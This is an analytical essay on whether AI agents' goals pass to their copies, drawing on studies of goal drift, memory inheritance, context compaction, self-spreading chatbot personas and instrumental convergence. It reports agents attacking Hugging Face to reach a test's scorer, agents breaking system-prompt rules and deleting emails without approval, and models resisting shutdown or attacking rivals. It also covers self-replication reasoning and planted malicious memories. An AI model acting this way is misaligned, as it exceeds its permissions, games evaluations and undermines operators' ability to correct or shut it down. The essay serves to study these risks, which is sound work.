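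Changing only the wording of a prompt seems to matter less. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), researchers had five language models rewrite their prompts. The models' descriptions of their own values shifted moderately with the wording, but their choices between actions in a scenario were highly stable. The two studies are consistent because a threat of disaster changes the problem itself, not just its wording.

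Some variation occurs even when both the weights and the context stay the same. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment in which models ranked statements ten times under identical conditions. Qwen3-32B produced the same ranking every time, a correlation of 1.000, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings were almost the same, at 0.997. For GPT-5.1 the correlation was only 0.473, even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove the random draw between possible next tokens. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half the items in a subjective task, predicting emojis, when they repeated it five times. This is only indirect evidence about values. Still, anyone comparing a copy with its parent should first measure how much the parent's own answers vary under identical conditions.

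### Preferences that hold across many questions

The best-known evidence that models have stable preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

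If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. A model that chose by tossing a coin would violate this in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

The researchers then tried to summarise each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. They treated the utility of an outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ_x and variance σ²_x, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

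P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x – μ_y) / √(σ²_x + σ²_y))

where Φ converts a distance, measured in standard deviations, into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Utilities of this kind predicted choices more accurately as models got larger. The researchers could also partly recover them from the numbers computed inside the model as it read about an outcome. This makes it less likely that the pattern was an accident of how they asked the questions.

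Different models' utilities also became more alike as the models got larger, probably because their developers train them on overlapping text. If this continues, the variance in preferences that comes from weights will shrink, even between models from different companies.

However, a model whose preferences are coherent across questions may still have different preferences in different contexts. The main experiments used one short question format and gave the model no role or job. They show in great detail what a model prefers in that setting, which is one point on its reaction norm. Larger models did answer more consistently when the researchers varied a comparison, but such variations are small compared with the difference between answering a questionnaire and running an investment fund.

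A preference also counts as an operative goal only if it influences behaviour. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility in just over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic method on seven newer models and four topics, and found preferences just as coherent. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. The paper then used those rankings in behavioural experiments and found a gap between what models preferred when asked and what motivated them. A model might therefore give the same ranking in every context even if that ranking has little effect on what it does as an agent.

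Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, questioned whether a single utility function can describe a model's judgments. They asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal what the person would pay to exchange one item for the other, but the models' answers didn't meet this condition. The models were estimating amounts based on somebody else's preferences, which limits the result's force as an objection to *Utility Engineering*. A model could be bad at estimating prices and still rank its own options consistently.

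### Trained values that resist instructions

A more direct test is to give an agent an instruction that conflicts with what it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) had three models complete twelve programming requests in a row while following a rule in the system prompt. Each rule favoured one value over another. One required the agent to export user records without anonymising them, because later work needed the full data, and the opposite rule required it to anonymise every record. In some runs, the code contained comments arguing against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly suggestion to a notice about outside auditors.

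GPT-5 mini followed the rule to export raw records when no comments argued for privacy, but broke it almost every time when they did. When the rule protected privacy and the comments argued for raw data, it almost never broke the rule. Another rule told the agent to skip a security check to save time. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini's violations rose with each request until, by the ninth, it broke the rule in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry on privacy and on whether to write passwords into code for convenience, but it hardly ever broke the rule about the security check.

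The asymmetry between the two sides probably reflects training. A programmer who finds a notice from the legal department could reasonably conclude that the employer's wishes have changed, but such good sense probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because comments for the opposite side were also available to the agents and most had little effect on these two models. However, the comments on each side differed in content and may not have been equally persuasive.

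Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception. It drifted mainly away from privacy, and in its messages to the user it openly described exporting records without anonymising them. Saebo and colleagues suggest that it may have had less safety training.

Haiku 4.5 seldom broke any rule until the comments appeared, so its behaviour depended on context as well as on its trained values. The weights seem to have fixed how much its behaviour would change under pressure in each direction. Similarly, Arike and colleagues noticed while designing their messages that the most effective ones appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers commonly train for.

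Zhang and colleagues found the same unevenness when they prompted models to criticise each value and rated the answers from –2 (strong criticism) to +2 (strong support). All ten models turned against six of the values, including power, achievement and tradition. None turned against self-direction or universalism (concern for all people and for nature), whose ratings averaged +0.57 and +0.79. Half the models turned against security, and half against benevolence.

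### Flat for some goals, steep for others

The evidence for changeable goals and the evidence for stable ones are compatible if the reaction norm is steep for some goals and flat for others. Suppose that c measures how strongly a context pushes an agent towards a goal, from 0 to 1, and that the agent's score for that goal is

z = a + kc + e

where a is its score without any push, k is the steepness of the reaction norm and e is chance variation. Agents with the same weights have the same a and k. If chance is unrelated to context, the variance among them is

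Var(z) = k²Var(c) + Var(e)

If half the agents have c = 0 and half have c = 1, Var(c) is 0.25. A steep reaction norm with k = 0.9 then adds about 0.2 to the variance in the goal. A flatter one with k = 0.1 adds 0.0025, about one-eightieth as much, although the agents' circumstances are just as varied.

Assigned tasks, such as earning profits or cutting emissions, seem to be among the goals that change most with context, as expected given that developers train models to take on whatever work the prompt describes. Convenience and speed are also easy to displace. Privacy, security and universalism are more stable in some models, at least when the context works against them. No value is stable in every respect, though. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study defended self-direction against criticism but gave it less priority when they had to choose quickly, and did the reverse with achievement.

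Among agents with the same weights, differences in any of these goals come from context or chance. But if GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 worked side by side, their weights would partly explain the differences in how they treated privacy, and exact copies of each model would keep its tendencies.

None of these experiments measured a goal that favours replication. Tests of whether models try to preserve themselves come closer. We can't infer from the results on privacy or profit how steep the reaction norm for replication would be.

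### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 showed how a large number of agents with mostly the same weights behaved outside a designed experiment. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

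About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol agents made up about 10% of the agents known to have used the board (122 of 1,196). If these rounded figures are right, about 30% of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 60% of those running the internal model. METR didn't make this comparison, and the two groups may have been active at different times, so the difference needn't come from their weights.

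Timing seems to have mattered most. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined. Participation was about 20% until one agent reported a breakthrough, then rose rapidly. Most agents that never joined had probably stopped running too early or arrived too late. The weights stayed the same throughout, so the rise must have come from what the agents were reading and doing.

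Their contexts were already alike before the attack. All of them were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill whose instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each task. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be solved that way. The agents that found the board had usually been given an impossible task and had started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were a small and unusual minority, and the 90% figure is not evidence of how the others would have behaved.

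METR used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail.

| Stated reason | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Access to the program that scored the test, or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
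| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

There is no matching count for the agents that stayed out, so their reasoning can't be compared with the joiners'. METR describes one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Many joiners also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

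Almost all the joiners wanted a passing score, and attacking Hugging Face was a way to get one that few had considered a day earlier. The wish to pass may have varied little between agents, since training or the shared instructions would have given it to all of them, while the aim of attacking a particular company depended on what was on the board that morning. Training may also have contributed to the cooperation, since one researcher told METR that the agents had learned to work with other agents in certain cases.

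The attackers were parallel runs, and none needed to inherit the goal from a parent. They had similar weights and similar tasks, and they saw the same messages. Only 25 of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so most seem to have joined the attack after seeing what the others had found.

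## Do prompts, memory and history carry a parent's goal to its copy?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no parent to give them their aim, but an agent that makes a copy can pass text on directly: its instructions, its memory files, the transcript of its work, a summary of that transcript, or a note to the copy. A goal travels this way only if the text reaches the copy, still expresses the goal when it gets there, and leads the copy to pursue it. The transmission fidelity is then the product of three probabilities:

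q = P(text arrives) × P(text still expresses the goal) × P(copy acts on it)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If the text always arrives, expresses the goal half the time and moves the copy to act in 80% of those cases, q is 0.4, even though the computer copied every file perfectly.

| Route | What the copy receives | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and identity files | The exact text | Edits by the agent or its operator |
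| Long-term memory | Notes or records from earlier sessions | Choices about what to record and condense |
| Raw history | The full transcript | Little, until it grows too long for the model to read |
| Summary of history | A short text by a model | The summariser's judgement of what matters |
| Instructions for a successor | A text addressed to the copy | The parent's own account of its work |

### Identity files

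*Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, March 2026) argues that an OpenClaw agent could replicate by moving only the text files that define it, including one named SOUL.md. This is much easier than stealing a leading model's weights, because the files take about a second to upload, even with a history and a to-do list, and anyone can download the surrounding software. However, the copy depends more heavily on outside services.

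The essay counts even a line the agent adds to its own history as a mutation. It predicts that later generations will become better at spreading and more inclined to spread, within the limits of the underlying models. The agents would have no sharp species boundaries and could split and combine freely.

A copy inherits an edit as text when it receives the edited file, but the edit may not affect the copy's goal, just as many DNA mutations don't affect the organism. A note about the user's taste in music could pass through a hundred generations of agents without affecting any agent's goal.

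The edits also differ from biological mutations in that a model writes them, often for a reason. One commenter on the essay expects agents to consider which changes would help them operate better and then deploy copies with those changes. Agents that share a model would probably think of similar improvements, so the same edit could appear in many lineages at once. It could then become common even if it didn't help any agent leave more copies.

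A model's weights also limit what an identity file can do. Another commenter points out that Claude has a fairly narrow range of characters whatever prompt it receives. If a copied agent switches to a different model, its files stay the same but its reaction norm changes, so the same words may produce a different goal. The essay proposes testing how often agents with different personalities try to spread. These tests would show whether the files affect this tendency, and comparing copies with their parents would show whether copies inherit it.

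### Is memory inheritance Lamarckian?

In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) survey agents that update their own memories, tools or weights. They argue that these agents inherit traits the way the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought organisms did, by receiving what their parents acquired during their lives. A dandelion that loses its top to a mower doesn't produce topless seedlings, but an agent can pass what it has learned directly to its descendants, including anything an attacker has planted.

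How much of a parent's goal passes through memory depends on how the memory is designed. Lin and colleagues compared OpenClaw with Hermes, another open-source framework. Neither lets old memories fade, but they differ in what they save. Hermes saves raw records of conversations, and a successor inherits its predecessor's whole collection. OpenClaw, with the memory plugin the researchers studied, saves an experience only if it scores well enough, then removes private details and condenses the rest into general patterns. A goal that showed only in how the parent handled particular conversations could therefore survive in Hermes's records but disappear from OpenClaw's.

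Lin and colleagues also tried to plant 40 malicious texts in each framework, using GPT-5 as the model. In Hermes, a background process that turns experience into reusable programs saved all 40. OpenClaw held all 40 for the user's approval. These tests measured whether the material persisted in the agent's files, not whether a copy would read it and adopt the attacker's goal.

The Lamarckian comparison is right in that what an agent acquires during its work can reach its copies, but only if they receive the memory files. The label also depends on what counts as the genotype. When an agent writes to one of its own files, *Personality Self-Replicators* calls the change a mutation, and Lin and colleagues call it an acquired trait. Both descriptions fit, though the Lamarckian one makes it clearer that the change responds to experience.

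Lin and colleagues add that planted memories spread efficiently because they pass to the next generation without selection to preserve them. Genes also pass from parent to offspring without selection, so the contrast with biology is weaker than it sounds. The more important difference is that acquired traits can change a population without selection. If every agent learns the same lesson and passes it on, the average trait shifts even when all agents leave the same number of copies. In the Price equation, this shift is part of the transmission term.

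The survey also warns that small losses add up. If each generation complies with safety rules 1% less than the last, compliance after 50 generations is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60% of its original level. This is a calculation, not a measurement, and it assumes that every copy starts from its parent's reduced level. Suppose instead that a copy does so with probability q and otherwise starts from the original level. If x is the average compliance in one generation, the average in the next is

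x′ = 0.99(qx + 1 – q)

Even when nine in ten copies inherit their parent's losses (q = 0.9), compliance levels off at about 91%, so most of the predicted decline does not happen.

### Taking over a drifting agent's history

A raw transcript may not include a goal, but it records what the agent did. Arike and colleagues had found signs that agents continue the patterns in their own history. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether agents would also continue a pattern started by a different model. They used the same simulated investment fund, stated the profit goal even more explicitly, and sent the agents messages that favoured the environment. Their drift score is based on the whole portfolio at each step, so an agent can bring it back to zero by selling the shares that conflict with its assigned goal.

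When each model started afresh, GPT-4o-mini drifted from the profit goal within 30 steps. Seven newer models (counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately) kept to it apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave the newer models the transcript of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue for ten more steps under the same pressure, repeating this with ten random seeds.

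Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the profit goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. Most models' results varied a lot between runs, so small differences in context may determine whether a model inherits the drift.

The models that took over from GPT-4o-mini must have drifted because of the context it left behind. Their weights differ from GPT-4o-mini's, so shared weights can't explain why they drifted as it did. The pressure alone can't explain it either, because the same models had resisted that pressure when they started afresh.

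That context included a fund full of the wrong shares as well as a transcript. In a harder version of the test, the goal in the prompt was to cut emissions during a first phase and then to make a profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the 32 steps of the first phase and ten more before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought its drift back to zero within ten steps. Most of the others recognised that the goal was now profit and spent new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the environmental shares they had inherited.

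Menon and colleagues count this as drift, because the prompt required agents to use the whole budget for the current goal. But a high score may partly reflect the holdings an agent inherited rather than its goal. In a run without a handover, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was its only objective and identified two holdings to sell, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

### Why did only some models recover?

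Menon and colleagues looked for a trait that would predict which models recovered. Clearer instructions explained some of the difference between models. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the profit goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. This addition had little effect on most other models.

The models that recovered may also prioritize the system prompt over later text. To test this, the researchers put the profit goal in the system prompt, then added a user message asking for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, which fits their recovery. But Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was among the models that drifted most after a handover. The Gemini models usually followed the user. Extended reasoning often helped after a handover, but it didn't guarantee recovery. The experiments therefore show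 that a recipient's weights affect how much drift it inherits, but not which feature of the weights is responsible.

A goal-reversal test came closer to copying because the same model worked before and after the goal changed. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to assign the emissions goal, without announcing the change, and watched for ten more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, in line with their history. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

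If a copy receives its parent's history along with new instructions, which one it follows may depend on its weights. The researchers had suspected that models would be especially likely to follow their own past outputs. The test can't confirm this because it included no matching run in which a model received another model's history.

Menon and colleagues also tested a hospital setting, with five seeds. The agent ordered an emergency room queue under instructions to put insured patients first, while news of deaths and complaints pushed it to put the sickest first. The drift score was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered after taking over from a drifting GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund, though differences in values or run length may also have mattered.

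| Model | Fund, after the handover | Fund, after its own goal changed | Emergency room, after the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered | Switched | Recovered |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovered | Switched | Recovered |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Recognised the goal, pursued it poorly | Switched | Recovered |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Recognised the goal, pursued it poorly | Usually switched | Recovered |
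| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Switched | Recovered |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Kept the old goal | Recovered |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept the old goal | Some drift remained |

A handover only approximates copying. The new agent replaces the old one rather than adding to the number of agents, and it has different weights. A true clone would have both the history and the weights of the agent that drifted, so it might keep drifting more often than these recipients did.

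The main handover also used a single drifting run as the parent. Estimating a parent-offspring slope would require different parents, such as drifting and non-drifting runs of the same model. Without a non-drifting parent for comparison, some of the effect could come from taking over any long transcript written by another model.

### What summaries leave out

A long-running agent eventually produces more text than its model can read at once. The surrounding software then has a model summarise the history, discards the original and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Most popular agents do this, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), and OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. Compaction resembles copying an agent and giving the copy only a summary of its parent's history, because the weights stay the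 same but the context restarts from the summary.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user approved. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction summarized its context. After compaction, when a message prompted it to continue without giving permission, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the restriction in only 25.

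After compaction, the agent still behaved as it had before in 70 sessions, but in 47 of those the restriction was missing from the summary. Judging by behaviour alone would therefore greatly overestimate how often the restriction was passed on. The restriction did affect behaviour when it stayed in the summary. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%).

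In a larger set of tests, the summarising methods kept only 17% of such restrictions on average. One model kept 98% in one setting and under 7% in another, and the methods kept far more from short histories than from long ones. When Wang and colleagues used a separate program to collect the restrictions and attach them to the summary, more than 90% survived.

The task usually survives better than the limits on it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave leading models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents could recover the goal and their progress from files they had written, but the rules existed only in the context. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped descriptions of what to build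 about one-sixth as often as instructions about how to work and what to leave alone.

If each compaction had lost a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2% would have survived ten rounds, but about a third did. Rules that survive the first summary may tend to survive later ones because they are much easier to retain than others. The comparison is rough because not every run reached a tenth compaction.

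Losing its limits could make a goal more likely to lead to replication, even if nobody wants more copies. Suppose an operator tells an agent to finish a large job quickly but never to run a second copy of itself. If the summary keeps the job but drops the limit, the next agent may start copies to save time. Losses of this kind all make copying more likely, so they wouldn't cancel out across a population. The next agent may not notice the loss, because errors in a summary can't be detected from the shortened context alone, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out.

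### Notes to a successor

Some compaction prompts call for a note to another agent. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the Codex prompt, which requests a "handoff summary for another LLM" covering progress, constraints, user preferences and next steps. The successor reads that another language model began the work, although the same model may have written the note.

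A note from a parent to its copy can pass on a goal without stating it. If an agent has been closing complaints without answering them, its note might list closing the remaining 200 as the next step. A copy that follows the note would continue the behaviour without reading that the aim is to lower the number of open complaints. Indexical goals, such as being the one that helps a user, may transfer less well because the note presents the parent as somebody else.

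The design of the handover also affects which goal the successor is more likely to follow. The method in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt word for word and adds the summary and the latest action with its result. A successor can therefore check its predecessor's summary against the original prompt. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, the summary replaced the task prompt as well, so the successor had to rely on its predecessor's version of the task.

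### Personas that people carry between chats

People can also do the copying. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) described chatbot personas that talked about spirals, recursion and their own awakening, and encouraged users to help more of them appear. Users shared "seeds", short prompts that bring out this sort of persona in a new chat, and "spores", longer records meant to let one particular persona continue, sometimes on another company's model. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that the personas began projects, such as spreading these texts, in about 30% of cases.

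If a persona leads its user to post a seed, and the seed produces a similar persona in someone else's chat, text has carried a replication-favouring tendency from one persona to the other. But the tendency may belong partly to the user. One commenter on Lopez's essay argued that people who believe a persona is conscious and in trouble would naturally try to help it, so any account of the spread has to explain those beliefs. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, calls the talk of parasites "fairly descriptive" so far and asks what it predicts. It also separates a persona's intent from the fitness of the pattern, which can spread well whether or not the persona intends it to.

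The evidence comes from public posts. Lopez searched hundreds of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and found only a few full transcripts. People who tried a seed without success had little reason to post about it. Nearly all the cases seemed to begin with ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o, and they became less common after OpenAI withdrew that model in August 2025 (it returned within days). The seeds and spores were still available, so the decline suggests the spread depended on particular weights as well as text.

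Lopez also thought the main themes had mostly arisen independently, because users were upset to find "their" discoveries in other people's posts. If so, many of the personas resembled one another without inheriting anything.

When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half produced the right sort of persona. That success rate may overstate q, because some of those chats might have produced one without the seed. If a similar persona appears without the seed with probability r, the success rate is q + (1 – q)r. A success rate of 0.5 then means q is 0.5 if r is zero, about 0.38 if r is 0.2, and zero if r is 0.5. Lopez didn't measure r, but thought such personas were fairly easy to bring out in almost any model if the user was trying to.

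## Can copies share a replication goal that none of them inherited?

If a persona that encourages its own spread appears in a chat where nobody has pasted a seed, the model's weights produced it in response to what the user wrote, and no earlier persona passed it on. In this process, called *re-induction*, the same goal arises separately in each copy because the copies have similar weights and are in similar circumstances.

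Suppose an agent is halfway through a long data analysis when it learns that its server will close before it can finish, so it starts a copy of itself on another server. That server's owner erases everything except the copy's weights and sets it to translating manuals. A week later the copy learns that its own server will close before it finishes them, and it starts a copy too. The copy inherited its way of responding to such closures from its parent through the weights, but the goal of making a copy arose separately in each agent when it learned its server would close.

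A parent and its copy can resemble each other because they have the same weights, because the copy received the parent's text, or because they work in similar circumstances. All three causes are present when a company clones an agent and gives the clone the same job.

### Why many different goals lead to staying in operation

Re-induction would be common if most goals gave an agent a reason to do the same thing. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that they do. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced AI systems of any design will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot that values only winning at chess. It can't win games while unplugged, so if it chooses whatever leads to the most wins, it will try to stop people unplugging it.

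Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some intermediate goals help achieve a wide range of final goals in most kinds of situation, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in operation is one of these, because an agent that still exists next year can usually work then toward any goal that extends that far.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Many people have good reason to file a tax return, he noted, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. His example also illustrates re-induction. A mother and daughter may both file tax returns every year, but the daughter didn't inherit the aim. Each works it out from her own wish to avoid trouble and a law that applies to both.

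He also treated inheritance and convergence as separate grounds for predicting what an AI system will do. A system made by copying a person's brain might inherit that person's motives. Convergent reasons would let us predict some of a system's aims even if we knew almost nothing about its final goals. For example, an agent that translates manuals and one that analyses data both have a reason to keep running, even though their jobs are unrelated.

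Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points to a gap in this argument. An agent may have several final goals, and staying in operation can help one while harming another. If an agent values both finishing its analysis and doing what its operator wants, an order to shut down puts these goals in conflict, and its response depends on how much weight it gives each. Such conflicts are likely to be common because developers train models to respect people's wishes.

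In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. The biases he found include one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping its current desires. Making a backup copy might leave less to chance, but it might leave more if the agent can't be sure what the copy will do.

Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent will prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects from continuing to run, and will press the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects from shutdown. So two copies with the same weights could behave in opposite ways if their circumstances gave them opposite preferences.

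### From staying in operation to making copies

In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that the chess robot would also copy itself onto other machines. But an agent can protect itself without making copies, so the prediction needs further premises. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, he argued that an agent with copies in several places loses less when one fails, and that several copies may achieve more than a single copy could.

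This reason for copying applies only if the copy pursues the parent's goal. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of running long enough to finish its job. It can start one copy elsewhere, which has its own 60% chance and takes up the job with probability q, the transmission fidelity. The chance that at least one of them finishes is

1 – 0.4(1 – 0.6q) = 0.6 + 0.24q

With perfect transmission, the copy raises the chance from 60% to 84%, but when q is 0.1, the chance rises only to 62.4%. If the agent requires a gain of more than 5 percentage points to make a copy, copying is worthwhile only when q is above about 0.21. An agent whose goal depends heavily on its context therefore has less reason to copy itself, provided it knows this about itself. Omohundro made the related point that copies would still usually protect themselves, because each would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal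 than of the others'.

Each extra backup also adds less than the one before. With q = 1, a second copy raises the chance from 84% to 93.6%, and a third raises it to 97.4%, so an agent that requires each copy to add at least 5 percentage points should stop at two. But its copies may make the same calculation. If every agent makes two backups without counting existing ones, the population triples each round. The number of copies that a re-induced goal leads to may therefore depend on what the copies know about one another.

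An agent that wants more resources could have reason to make many more copies of itself. Bostrom imagined space probes that build copies of themselves and gather resources across much of the universe. The sender would have to supply resources only for the first successful probe, so launching it could be worthwhile even for an agent that cared about just one small region of space. He added that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to acquire resources. Agents that must pay for every hour of computing are closer to this case.

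An agent may also have better options than copying itself. It could save its results so that someone else can finish the task, ask for more time, or create what Omohundro calls proxy agents, which promote its goal without being copies of it. If its goal is to be the one who helps a user, a copy might even compete with it.

Copying can also replace self-preservation. Bostrom observed that software able to copy itself has little need to preserve any particular running instance, because its copies can continue to pursue its goal. An agent with a working backup might accept shutdown, so a test of resistance to shutdown could miss some of the agents most inclined to copy themselves.

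### Agents that could reproduce in a simulation

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let language-model agents reproduce without telling them to. They based their simulation on Sugarscape, a model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Their agents used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still, and 150 to produce an offspring. They gained 50 by stepping onto an energy source, and died if they ran out of energy. The prompt described the rules and the available actions, including reproduction, but gave the agents no goal.

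In the main reproduction test, the researchers used only GPT-4o-mini because the growing population was expensive to run. They disabled attacking and sharing and made energy plentiful. The agents reproduced so often and died so rarely that the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. All of them had the same weights and starting prompt, but most reproduced soon after reaching 150 units of energy, while a substantial minority saved up much more first.

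The researchers also looked at the average energy at which each agent reproduced, μ, and the variance of that energy, σ². The two followed the relationship

σ² = 1.06μ^1.80

Agents that waited for twice as much energy therefore had about three and a half times as much variance. Biologists have found this kind of relationship, called Taylor's law, in natural populations. The formula describes how the agents differed but doesn't explain why.

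The shared tendency to reproduce was plausibly re-induced in each agent, because all the agents read the same list of actions and had the same weights. Masumori and Ikegami didn't measure whether offspring timed their reproduction as their parents did, so it's unknown whether the differences in timing were heritable.

It is also unclear whether reproduction was a goal. The agents had no other task, and reproduction was one of only a few things they could do. Agents that chose at random among the actions they had enough units for would also have reproduced, and the paper reports no comparison with such agents. In an example from another experiment, an agent stayed where it was despite having 343 units, more than twice the amount needed to produce an offspring.

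Another test put survival in conflict with a task. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the north of the grid within 20 steps. The route was safe in some trials but crossed poison in others, where the prompt warned that an agent stepping on the poison would soon die.

| Model | Followed the task, safe route | Followed the task, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33.3% |
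| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% |

All these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each model had about six trials per route. If so, the drop for GPT-4o-mini, the model in the reproduction test, was a difference of one trial. The drops for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were differences of four trials each, which are harder to attribute to chance.

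Refusing to cross the poison doesn't necessarily show a wish to survive, because an agent that cared only about the treasure could also refuse if it expected to die before collecting it. The three models that always crossed may have died on the way, since they made only about half as much progress northward as they did on the safe route.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models absorb survival habits from human writing. Such habits could produce re-induction, as instrumental reasoning could. But an agent that values survival only as a means should stop protecting itself when survival no longer helps its task, whereas an agent with a learned habit might continue.

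### How much rewording changes self-preservation

In a further test, the researchers put two agents with little energy side by side on a grid with no food, where either could kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", it attacked in only 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either wording, and five of the eight models never attacked. (The paper's text and table disagree about how the sentence affected Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

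Rewording also had large effects in a shutdown test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

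A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. They also stopped when told they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This is hard to explain if the models were trying to survive. They may have been trying to finish their assigned problems and misunderstood which instruction took priority.

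Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about whether to upgrade a piece of AI software. They presented each decision twice with the same facts, casting the model as the existing system in one version and as its proposed replacement in the other. The replacement's average test score was always higher, by up to 5 percentage points.

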